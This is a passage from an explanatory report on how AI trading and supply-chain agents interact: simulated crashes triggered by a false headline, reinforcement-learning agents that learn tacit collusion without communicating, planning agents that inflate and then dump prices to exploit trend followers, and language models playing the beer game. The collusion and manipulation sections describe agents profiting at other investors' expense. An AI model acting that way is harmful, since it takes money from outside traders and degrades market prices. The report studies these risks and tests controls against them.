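This happens because of how they learn. Suppose the fund pays 2 with a probability of 80%, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each time the fund goes bust, the agent's estimate of that value moves a tenth of the way towards zero. Five failures in a row take it from 1.6 to about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from withdrawing, so the agent starts to withdraw. The chance of five given rounds all failing is only 1 in 3,125, but each training run lasted 500,000 rounds. As with the learning market makers earlier, the agent can then return to staying only by trying it at random, and it does so less often as training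 goes on. Agents that learn separately can thus all learn to withdraw unnecessarily, without copying each other or sharing a language model.

### Similar opinions and similar rules

The next question is which kinds of similarity would move a whole market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a future in which AI agents manage savings for large numbers of clients. The simulated market has 20 large American shares, whose price moves are drawn from real ones between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms opinions about the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades.

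In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. Kohli calculates that if clients' agents were split among providers in the same proportions, their opinions would vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Spreading the agents equally over a great many providers would raise that number only to 3.5. The calculation uses the correlation from Ross and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence for their result. It also assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions comes from the individual client.

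In Kohli's simulation, relying on one provider did not make market-wide crashes worse. Replacing today's mix with ten equally popular providers changed the size of the worst falls by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. An agent's ratings of companies mostly move money from one share to another. If a model rates Microsoft above Exxon, its clients' agents buy Microsoft and sell Exxon, and the market as a whole hardly moves.

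The whole market falls only if agents sell nearly everything at the same time, and in the simulation their safety rules made them do so. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of 15%. The agents measured volatility the same way, so they tended to sell on the same days. Older automated advisers reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days. Agents that had the same opinions as these advisers but checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

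Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In 2020, when the shares fell by about 40% at the start of the pandemic, the agents made the fall nearly 9 percentage points deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and started buying back before the bottom, so the low point was no lower than without them. Three measures together reduced the worst falls by 63%: giving clients different trigger levels, spreading large sales over five days, and capping the agents' share of trading on bad days.

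Concentration mattered a great deal when only one provider made a mistake. If the model with 80% of the clients became too pessimistic for five days, the market fell about 1.05%. If the same thing happened to one of ten providers with equal shares, the market fell 0.19%. When all providers made the mistake together, their market shares hardly mattered.

Kohli also concludes that shared models cause crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same share together. The simulation provides only weak evidence that the number of providers is to blame. Switching to ten equal providers reduced crowding by at most 5%, while making advice more personal reduced it by 10% to 15%.

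The finding that concentration doesn't affect market-wide selling depends on how Kohli built the agents, which follow formulas and have the same safety rules whichever provider they use. If a popular language model set those rules, or often recommended that clients move everything into cash, the choice of provider could matter much more. Distinguishing opinions from rules is still useful, because a regulator who counted only the companies that supply the models would miss the most dangerous selling in this simulation.

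### One headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first tested how language models behave and then simulated many of them trading together. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares and received recent prices, its profit or loss and, in half of the cases, a false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting.

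With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case, and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the headline, the models had little in common. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, although it sometimes sold when it was losing money.

The researchers also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time in response to a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. In response to the false AP tweet of 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. Better judgement is therefore possible, but Luna didn't show it consistently.

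The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. Value-based traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, and they buy more the further it falls. Each sale moves the price more when the market is already volatile. Every agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents took to decide in the researchers' tests. Their decisions are spread across each four-minute period. A fall of 5% or more counts as a flash crash.

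The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. With 400 agents, which together owned 120,000 shares, the price fell by about 9.6% on average. When a single seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%, because the value-based traders had time to buy.

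Wang and Saxena then removed the headline and had an outside seller cause a crash about as deep as the one in 2010. Without agents, the price fell by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it fell by 17.3% because they sold as their losses grew, an example of the price feedback described earlier. With 400 Gemini agents, it fell by 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%.

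The researchers added a version of the trading pause that American exchanges apply to individual shares. It starts if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its average over the last five minutes. It didn't start in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the crash with an outside seller, the pause started about twice per run, and the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

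**Controls on the agents.** Two other controls worked much better, and neither has to wait for the language model. One freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually steep fall within a minute. The other limits how many shares an agent can hold and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | False headline | Small outside sale | Large outside sale |
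|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With both controls, the agents no longer deepened either outside sale, and the headline caused only a small fall. Making agents check a second source before acting on news eliminated the headline's effect but had no effect on the outside sales, where agents were reacting to prices.

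The loss limit works only because it stops the agent from trading. A stop-loss at 3% makes the agent sell instead. In 400 of 450 tests with this stop-loss, the price fell by more than half, because each sale pushed more agents past the same limit. An owner with a single agent would probably think the stop-loss was safer.

A drawback of the freeze is that it also stops agents when there is no shock, an average of 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents. Wang and Saxena found that the two controls still helped investors when bad news was true, because uncontrolled agents sold far below the new, lower value.

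Mixing different models in the same market helped less than varying when the agents acted. With the three models mixed equally, 400 agents still crashed the market every time after the headline, because all three tended to sell. They deepened the outside crash to 12.8%, less than DeepSeek alone did, because the models responded differently to falling prices. Varying the timing helped more because two agents that sell eight minutes apart put much less strain on buyers than two that sell together. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 did so in 97%.

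### How the results fit together

The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the agents were given information in different ways. Hansen and Lee gave agents different information and found that they rarely copied each other. Ross and colleagues, and Wang and Saxena, gave agents the same information and found that they often did the same thing. Agents can therefore act alike without copying each other. Less herding should reduce bubbles in which people buy because others are buying, but it offers no protection when every agent reads the same false report.

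Kohli's result is also compatible with Wang and Saxena's. In both simulations, a shared reaction to falling prices made a crash deeper, whether it came from a written rule or a language model's tendency. Using several models helped little unless their reactions differed. On this evidence, AI agents can act alike enough to move a market, but it is much harder to say how often they will.

At today's scale, AI agents could plausibly disrupt a small company's shares, but hardly the whole market. Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents would be enough for a crash in a market five times as liquid as their basic one, and they point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. That comparison makes the danger look much closer than it is, because the simulated agents each own $30,000 of the same share, or $45 million in total. Robinhood's agentic accounts held just over $250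 million in total in October 2026, an average of less than $1,700 each, spread over many investments. To match the simulation, about 18% of that money would have to be in one share that isn't very heavily traded.

We also can't learn from simulations who would trade against the agents. The value-based traders in Wang and Saxena's market always know the true value and never run out of money, which makes the market safer than a real one. But it has no professional traders who learn to expect the agents' sales. Such traders might buy when the agents oversell, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. Many owners might also switch off their agents after the first bad loss.

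Shared rules can matter at a large scale. According to Kohli, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion under "portfolio insurance" when share prices crashed in October 1987. Portfolio insurance used formulas that sold as prices fell, much like the safety rules in the simulation. In August 2007, investment funds that used similar mathematical strategies held similar shares and sold them together. Human-run firms have therefore acted alike too, so it is useful to compare AI agents with the investors they replace, who were never fully independent.

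The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos*, a simulated market for AI portfolio managers. The project, which was still under way in June 2026, will compare managers that use language models with managers that follow fixed rules. It will examine how they interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The comparison with rule-based managers should be especially useful because most experiments so far have compared AI agents with people, random traders or no agents at all.

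But Project Logos will also be a simulation, so it can't supply the missing number, which is the correlation between real agents' orders. Kohli suggests a way to measure it without revealing anyone's trades. Each broker would rescale each agent's net trades to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and report only the total. The square of the combined total should average *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*, where *N* is the number of agents and *r* is the average correlation between them. For 400 agents, an average of 400 would mean that they were independent, and an average of 16,360 would mean that *r* was 0.1. The calculation would have to cover bad days separately, because agents that trade independently for most of the year may still sell together on those days.

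## Can agents that never communicate still collude or manipulate prices?

Two agents that never communicate can still infer roughly what the other is doing, because every large order moves the price. If an agent buys 150 contracts and the price rises twice as far as an order of that size would normally push it, somebody else has probably bought about as many. An agent that remembers this can trade differently next time. In theory that is enough for tacit collusion, meaning behaviour that keeps profits above the competitive level without any agreement or message. Those extra profits come from other investors, whereas agents that herd into a bad trade usually lose money themselves.

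Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading agents learn to do this. Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, usually two of them, know exactly what the asset will pay. These are the learning agents.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
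- Information-insensitive investors know only what such assets are worth on average. They buy when the price is below that average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total orders from speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them, and sets one price for everyone. It tries to hold little stock and to keep the price near the true value.

Each round has a new asset that pays out at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day.

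Suppose such an option is worth $10 on average, but both speculators know that this one will pay $16. The information-insensitive investors sell 100 contracts for every dollar the price rises above $10. The market maker wants to hold as few contracts as possible, so it raises the price by $1 for every 100 contracts the speculators buy. If each speculator buys 150, the price is $13 and each makes $3 a contract, or $450. The table gives one speculator's profit for two order sizes.

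| | The other buys 150 | The other buys 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 150 | $450 | $375 |
| Buy 200 | $500 | $400 |

Buying 200 is better whatever the other speculator does, so two rational speculators in a single round would both buy 200 and make $400 each. A cartel would have each of them buy 150. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but outsiders benefit when the players fail to cooperate. Competition brings the price to $14, closer to the true value of $16 than the cartel's $13, and the investors on the other side lose $800 instead of $900.

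### The learning rule

The speculators in the experiment use Q-learning. The earlier examples left out how an agent values the future, which matters here. The full rule for updating an estimate is

new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* × [*π* + *ρ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)].

- *Q*(*s*, *x*) is the agent's estimate of its total profit, now and later, if it takes action *x* in situation *s*. Here the action is the size of an order, and the situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and this round's true value.
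- *π* is the profit the agent has just made.
- max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′) is the agent's highest estimate for any action in the situation that comes next, *s*′.
- *ρ* is the weight on the future. At 0.95, the value in the experiment, a dollar in the next round counts as 95 cents.
- *α* is how far one result moves the estimate. At 0.01, the estimate moves a hundredth of the way.

Suppose an agent's estimate for buying 150 contracts is $8,000, the value of earning $400 a round forever when *ρ* is 0.95. The agent places that order and makes $450, and its highest estimate for any order in the next situation is $9,000. The part in square brackets is 450 + 0.95 × 9,000, or about $9,000, so the estimate moves 1% of the way there, to $8,010. No other estimate in the table changes, including those for orders the agent didn't place.

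The agents choose almost entirely at random at first, but hardly ever do so by the end of training. The rule does not mention rivals, punishment or cooperation.

### Holding back under threat

When there was hardly any noise trading, two agents captured about 75% of the extra profit that a cartel would make over competing traders. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level because two competing speculators already earn most of what a cartel would. Each agent made roughly 54 a round in the model's units. The model's formulas give about 49 under competition and 55 in a cartel.

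Orders stayed small because a large one reduced later profits. In the example, once the option has paid $16, a price of $13 means that both speculators bought 150, and a price of $13.50 means that one of them bought 200. Suppose both respond to the higher price by buying 200 in each of the next two rounds, and the news is equally good each time. The speculator that first bought 200 gains $50 in that round, but then makes $400 instead of $450 in each of the next two. Discounted to the first round, those losses come to $50 × 0.95 + $50 × 0.95², or about $93, so the larger order wasn't worth it. With *ρ* at 0.5 they would come to only $37.50, and the larger order would be profitable. Dou and colleagues likewise found more collusion between agents that gave more weight to the future.

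After training, the researchers disturbed the price with unexpected random orders. An order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led the agents to trade more aggressively in the following round, and by similar amounts, as a threshold would produce. The reaction was much weaker one round later. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last round's price from what the agents could observe, and the extra profit fell to zero.

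The agents learned to punish each other without having any concept of punishment. Each agent keeps a table estimating how much large and small orders will earn in each situation. Early in training, when rivals choose at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so both agents come to prefer them. Once both always place large orders, they earn less than expected, and the estimates for large orders fall. The agents also occasionally try small orders at random, and in situations where the last price move was moderate, the estimates for small orders eventually become higher. When both agents place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, so the same situation recurs in the next round. After a large price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so the agents return to them for a while. This looks like a threat to an outsider, but it happens only because the two agents'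 estimates happen to fit together.

### Giving up after bad luck

The threat works only if agents can infer a rival's order from the price. Suppose an extra-large order moves the price by 50 cents. If noise traders typically buy or sell 5 contracts, they move the price by only 5 cents, so the extra-large order is easy to detect. If they typically trade 500 contracts, they move it by $5, which hides the order's effect.

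The agents still made more than the competitive profit in such a market, even though we would expect competition to return. When the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order for a round, it earned more at its rival's expense. The rival did not retaliate, so something other than the threat of retaliation was keeping the orders small.

Dou and colleagues trace it to how the agents learn from luck. In the earlier example of an option that pays $16, if noise traders buy 500 contracts, they raise the price by $5. Speculators who bought 200 contracts each lose $600, while those who bought 150 each lose $300. If noise traders sell 500 instead, the large orders make $1,400 and the small ones $1,200. Profits therefore vary more on large orders.

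Lucky and unlucky rounds do not cancel out in the agent's table. After a lucky round, the estimate for a large order is too high, so the agent keeps placing large orders and soon corrects it. After a run of unlucky rounds, the agent stops placing large orders and seldom tries them again, just as the Q-learning investors in the withdrawal experiment gave up on a good fund. Here the mistake is profitable because both agents make it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price threat.

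Neither route works well at moderate noise. Prices are too erratic for the threat to work, but bad luck isn't severe enough to put the agents off large orders for good. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Goldstein writes that the agents collude at low and high noise "but not in the middle". In the original study, however, the agents kept part of the extra profit at every level of noise, though less of it at moderate levels.

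Either way, the market gets worse. Prices reflect less of what the speculators know, as with the $13 price in the example. Liquidity also falls. Speculators who compete trade 400 contracts on $6 of good news, or $1.50 of news per 100 contracts, while those who hold back trade 300 on the same news, or $2 per 100. A market maker that has learned this moves the price more after any order, even one from a noise trader that knows nothing.

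Who loses money depends on the amount of noise in the market. With very little noise, the information-insensitive investors lost all of the roughly 108 a round that the two agents made. With a lot of noise, these investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker broke even in both cases. According to the model's formulas, the information-insensitive investors would have lost about 98 a round even if the speculators had competed, so most of their loss comes from trading with better-informed traders, and collusion adds about a tenth.

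### Agents that plan

The second study by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), is about manipulation and is more relevant to crashes. It describes a market that also contains trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct a wrong price.

The agents can also plan. Goldstein describes ordinary Q-learning as reactive, since an agent only adjusts to results it has already had. A planning agent has a built-in way to predict how its actions will change later situations, and it uses those predictions to choose what to do. This matters when a profitable plan begins with a step that looks like a mistake.

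Here is such a plan, with invented numbers. A share trades at $100, and two agents learn that it is really worth $110. Every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1.

1. The agents buy 1,200 shares between them. The price climbs to $112, and they pay $106 on average. The last 200 shares cost more than they are worth.
2. Trend followers notice the rise and buy 600 shares at an average of $115, which takes the price to $118.
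3. The agents sell 800 shares as the price comes back down to $110, at an average of $114. They keep the other 400, which are worth $110 each.

The agents make $8,000. Without trend followers, they could have made at most $5,000, by buying until the price reached $110 and then stopping. The other $3,000 comes from the trend followers, who lose that amount by paying $115 for shares worth $110.

A reactive agent could in principle find this sequence by trial and error, since *ρ* makes later profits count, but in the experiments it didn't. The planning agents did, without exchanging messages, when there was enough trend following in the market. The price path Goldstein describes has the same shape as the example. After a real rise in value, the agents push the price well past the new value, then wind down their positions until the price returns to it. In the slides for the same forum, Goldstein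 (2026) calls the last stage a "crash-like reversal". The pattern also occurs in reverse, with a price that falls too far and then recovers.

Dou's summary gives two reasons why this is harder to sustain than simply holding back. First, each agent would like to sell before the other at the top of a bubble. In the example, the first 400 shares sold fetch $116 on average and the next 400 only $112, so an agent that sells before its partner makes $1,600 more. If both expect this, the bubble may never form. Second, when the bubble doesn't form, there is little profit to take away from the agent that prevented it, so the threat of punishment is weak. The agents overcame these problems with what Dou calls compounded price triggers, a more elaborate version of the threshold in the first study.

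Prices became more volatile and more fragile as a result. Goldstein gives no figure for the increase, so it is hard to compare with the other causes of volatility. It is still worrying, because this behaviour causes sudden price falls on purpose, or at least as part of a plan, whereas the collusion in the first study only makes prices less accurate. It also exploits the trend followers who deepen ordinary crashes.

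### Would it happen in a real market?

The agents in the first study are very simple. Each chooses among 15 order sizes in 3,100 situations, so a table of 46,500 numbers holds everything it learns. Real order books have vastly more states, and a trading firm would use neural networks instead of a table. But reinforcement learning is in real use, and American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it.

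The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of training before their strategies stabilised. At one round a second during American stock market hours, that would take between three years and more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds first train such agents in simulated markets, as developers of self-driving cars do with simulated roads. Simulation solves the time problem, but the agents in the experiment also adjusted to each other over millions of rounds. Rival firms do not share a simulator, so each would train its agent against a guess at what the others do. Agents trained separately in this way may not collude when they trade in the same market.

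The price threat worked mainly when the noise traders' typical order was below about 3 units. By comparison, one agent's typical order is a little over 100 units in the main version of the model, going by its formulas. Few busy markets have so little random trading, so collusion that relies on the threat is the less likely kind in practice. The threat also needed many information-insensitive investors. When there were few of them, the market maker concentrated on working out the true value, and the threat failed at every level of noise. The kind of collusion that results from bad luck took over once the noise traders' typical order passed about 20 units, which seems a much easier condition to meet.

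**Other algorithms.** Collusion survived when the researchers changed *α* and the rate of random tries, when the agents had different values of *α*, and when a second layer of Q-learning chose *α* for them. Letting the agents observe a longer history made the price threat more effective. But all these variants used Q-learning. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, in a market calibrated to realistic returns. Its agents behaved broadly like an ideal investor who knows exactly how the market works, although they did less well in some conditions. This is only indirect evidence, because the agents were compared with an ideal investor and not a cartel, but it suggests that better learners may make fewer of the mistakes that "artificial stupidity" depends on.

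As the number of speculators grew, up to nine, they captured a smaller share of the cartel's extra profit, and the market became more liquid and accurate. Newcomers with better software probably threaten collusion more than additional agents do. In the noisy version of the option example, a newcomer that had worked out the right order size would buy 225 contracts while its rival bought 150. It would make about $506 on average instead of $450, and the rival would not retaliate.

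In a March 2025 version of the first study, Dou and colleagues accept that a better algorithm could disrupt this kind of collusion, but they think firms are unlikely to adopt one because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This isn't convincing, because each firm gains if it upgrades and the others don't, and falls behind if they upgrade and it doesn't. The choice between 150 and 200 contracts has the same structure. Trading firms already spend a great deal trying to outdo each other's programs.

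For language-model traders, the evidence on collusion is so far indirect. The agents that Ouyang and Sui tested expected price rises to continue, which would make them trend followers, more likely to be exploited by the planning agents than to collude with them. The identical copies in the withdrawal experiment often failed to act together, which would make collusion harder. But neither experiment was designed to detect collusion, and a language model doesn't need 20 million rounds to learn about it, because its training data already includes descriptions of cartels.

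Goldstein is more confident than this would suggest. Experiments on people always leave doubt about whether the subjects would act the same way outside the laboratory. He argues that AI agents don't distinguish between the laboratory and a real market, so the results are "quite credible" for real markets. In his slides, he claims only that experiments on AI agents are less exposed to this problem.

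He is right that a Q-learning agent won't behave better because an economist is watching, though a language model might, because it reads a description of its situation. But the market in these experiments is artificial, and the first study's results show how much that matters. Changing the amount of noise replaced one mechanism with another, and removing one piece of information ended the collusion. An agent in a real market would face different noise, different rivals and a different pricing rule. Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want to see a version built on real data.

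Nobody has yet shown that agents collude without communicating in real trading, since the public can't tell which firms use which algorithms. Gary Gensler, when he chaired the SEC, said that high-frequency programs were already cooperating without human input, but an official's remark is weak evidence. The experiments show that even simple agents can collude without communicating in a securities market, but not how common this is.

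### Whose intent?

American competition law, mainly Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to securities trading as well as to ordinary goods. To prove a violation, the authorities normally look for communication between rivals or evidence of a shared intention, because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking and so usually leave messages. Dou and colleagues list earlier research on possible exceptions, such as the reluctance of Nasdaq market makers to quote prices in odd eighths of a dollar. But the autonomous agents in the studies discussed here never communicate, so they leave no messages to find.

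Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Brown counted 322 uses of it and its variants in the first study, and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about the word's legal meaning, but investors who lose $900 instead of $800 lose the extra $100 whether or not anyone intended it. The economists define collusion by its results. Under their definition, agents collude when they together earn more than they would in competition, and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by trading more.

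Brown's objection is strongest where the collusion comes from bad luck in learning. An agent that buys 150 contracts instead of 200 looks like a cautious trader, and no law obliges anyone to buy more. Even a single informed speculator limits its trades to avoid moving the price. To punish the owner, a court would have to treat a learning error as an offence. Where agents collude through the price threat, a regulator could at least cite a pattern of retaliation, but would find it only by testing the agent, as the researchers did. Banning agents from remembering past prices would remove the threat, but Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory can make the learning errors worse.

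Manipulation cases have a similar difficulty. Market makers legally cancel orders all day, so Sarao's spoofing was a crime only because of his intent. The planning agents buy real shares and sell them later, without placing any false orders. Their owner may have asked only for profit, and their developer may never have thought of trend followers.

If several firms bought their agents from the same supplier, prosecutors would at least have contracts to examine. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when a supplier, the hub, helps its customers coordinate without dealing with each other directly. But buying the same popular product is not in itself an agreement to collude, and Dou and colleagues consider identical algorithms helpful to collusion but not necessary for it.

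Language-model agents could be easier for courts to judge, because they usually write out their reasons. If an agent wrote that it was keeping its orders small so that its rivals would do the same, a court would have something close to evidence of intent. The court would still have to decide whether that intent belonged to the owner, who may never have read what the agent wrote.

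## What goes wrong when agents move goods?

Agents that order stock or choose routes can also make each other worse off, but the result rarely looks like a market crash. When a share price falls, everyone sees it and can sell within seconds. A factory's ordering agent sees only its own customers' orders, and whatever it orders arrives weeks later. The main problem is that orders swing more widely at each step from shop to factory. Routing agents mostly see the same roads, and they make each other worse off when they all pick the same one.

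### Why factories see bigger swings than shops

*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. They noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while shops' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble varied even more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) describe the same pattern at Hewlett-Packard, where resellers' orders for printers varied much more than customers' purchases, and orders for the chips inside varied more still.

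Business schools teach the effect with the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides only how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Players pay for every case they have in stock, and more for every case they owe a customer. Shipments typically take two weeks, and orders also take time to arrive. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying. In the classic game they all try to minimise the chain's total cost, so greed doesn't explain what goes wrong.

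A common mistake is to forget about beer that is already on its way. A wholesaler that is ten cases short orders ten. A week later nothing has arrived, so it is still ten cases short and orders ten more.

But the bullwhip effect doesn't require a mistake. Suppose a retailer sells 10 cases a week and aims to have two weeks' worth of average sales in stock or on order. It calculates the average from the last five weeks. One week it sells 15. The average rises from 10 to 11 and the target from 20 to 22, so the retailer orders 17 cases, which is 15 to replace what it sold and 2 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target goes back to 20, and the retailer orders only 8. Its orders ranged from 8 to 17 cases even though its sales only ranged from 10 to 15.

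In general, if the target covers *L* weeks (the delivery time plus one) and the average covers *p* weeks, the retailer's order is

(1 + *L*/*p*) × the latest week's sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales *p* weeks earlier.

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders (the square of their standard deviation) is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of sales. This multiplies out to

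1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

Chen, Drezner and colleagues derived this as a lower bound in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000). The variance is higher if the retailer keeps a safety stock and adjusts it to how much sales have varied. With *L* at 2 and *p* at 5, as in the example, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12.

The retailer buys from a wholesaler that uses the same method. If the wholesaler knows only the retailer's orders, which jump from 10 to 17 cases, it raises its own target by 2.8 and orders 19.8. If the retailer shares its sales figures, the wholesaler knows that average sales rose by only 1, so it raises its target by 2 and orders 19. The table gives the variance of the last firm's orders as a multiple of the variance of customers' purchases.

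| Firms in the chain | Without shared sales data (at least) | With shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.3 |

Without shared data, each firm multiplies the variance by at least 2.12. When firms share data, the formula still applies, but *L* is the sum of all the firms' values, which is 4 for two firms. Sharing removes about a sixth of the added variance in a chain of two firms and more than half in a chain of four. The rest remains because each firm adjusts its own stock to cover its own delay, even though all the firms have the same data and forecast.

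Averaging sales over a longer period can help more than communication does. If each firm averages 20 weeks of sales instead of five, the bound for four firms that share nothing falls from 20 to about 2.2. But each firm then takes months to notice a real change in demand. More sophisticated forecasting can also make orders more erratic. Chen and colleagues show that this happens when a retailer tries to estimate a trend in sales, even if there is no trend.

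When goods are scarce, a buyer can get a larger share by ordering more than it needs. Suppose a factory has 80 cases for two shops that each want 50, and divides them in proportion to what the shops order. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 100 instead, it gets 53 and leaves 27 for the other. If both order 100, each gets 40 again, but the factory now has orders for 200 cases and may expand to meet them. A stock agent whose score depends on keeping the shelves full would have good reason to learn to over-order, much like the shipper's agent earlier that booked three trucks for one load.

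In real companies the bullwhip effect is common but usually mild. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012) covers 4,689 listed American companies between 1974 and 2008. About two-thirds of them bought from suppliers more erratically than they sold to customers, while the other third avoided the effect. For the median company, the added variability was 6.7% of the variability of demand, compared with 112% for the retailer in the example. Company totals probably hide part of the effect, because swings in different products cancel out.

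### AI agents in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with copies of a language model and compared their costs with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, had roughly twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had costs 77% lower. Agents that can't talk to each other can therefore beat people who can't either, even without using today's leading models.

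Results differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customers and instructions. In the table, variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| | Average cost | Costliest game | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
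| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages above imply that the students' average cost was roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than a typical student team's.

Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip", because the differences between games grew from the retailer to the factory and from the early weeks to the later ones. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it. Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help. They attribute this to the model having no stable ordering policy and making systematic errors, such as overreacting to shortages, that turn up in most of its answers.

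Telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. A five-week sales history with an analysis of its ups and downs helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

Another measure, which needed no communication during the game, capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. With this limit, Qwen's average cost fell by 22%, although Long and colleagues elsewhere put the saving at only 3%. The cost of the most expensive game fell by 45%, and variation fell to 12%. Setting such a limit requires knowing roughly what demand will be, and a limit that is too tight would stop agents from responding to a real surge.

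The joint training in the table used reinforcement learning. One model learned from the experience of all four firms, and separate copies of it then played the game without sharing information. When each firm instead trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that improving each firm separately isn't enough. But selfish goals may not be the cause, because the version of joint training behind their main results also scored each order on that agent's own later costs. The clearest difference is that joint training pooled the four firms' experience in one model. The separate models may have failed because each was learning alongside three other learners, like the Q-learning market makers described earlier.

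In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a conflict between one firm's interest and the chain's. They gave each agent the goal of minimising its own costs, and put one stronger model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) among three weaker ones (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1). When the stronger model ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell, which would give that firm a reason to upgrade, but the chain's total cost rose above its level with four weaker models.

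The conflict disappeared when the agents could see each other's stock and unfilled orders. Sharing this information also roughly halved the average variance of orders for DeepSeek-V3 and more than halved it for GPT-5. Four strong models with shared information had the lowest total cost. Without sharing, the bullwhip effect persisted in every mix of models, even though the agents were told that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. Like people, the agents took too little account of beer already on its way.

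*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that skill at one stock problem doesn't guarantee success in a supply chain. GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini 2.5 model avoided common human biases when ordering for a single selling period, but their results on the bullwhip effect were disappointing.

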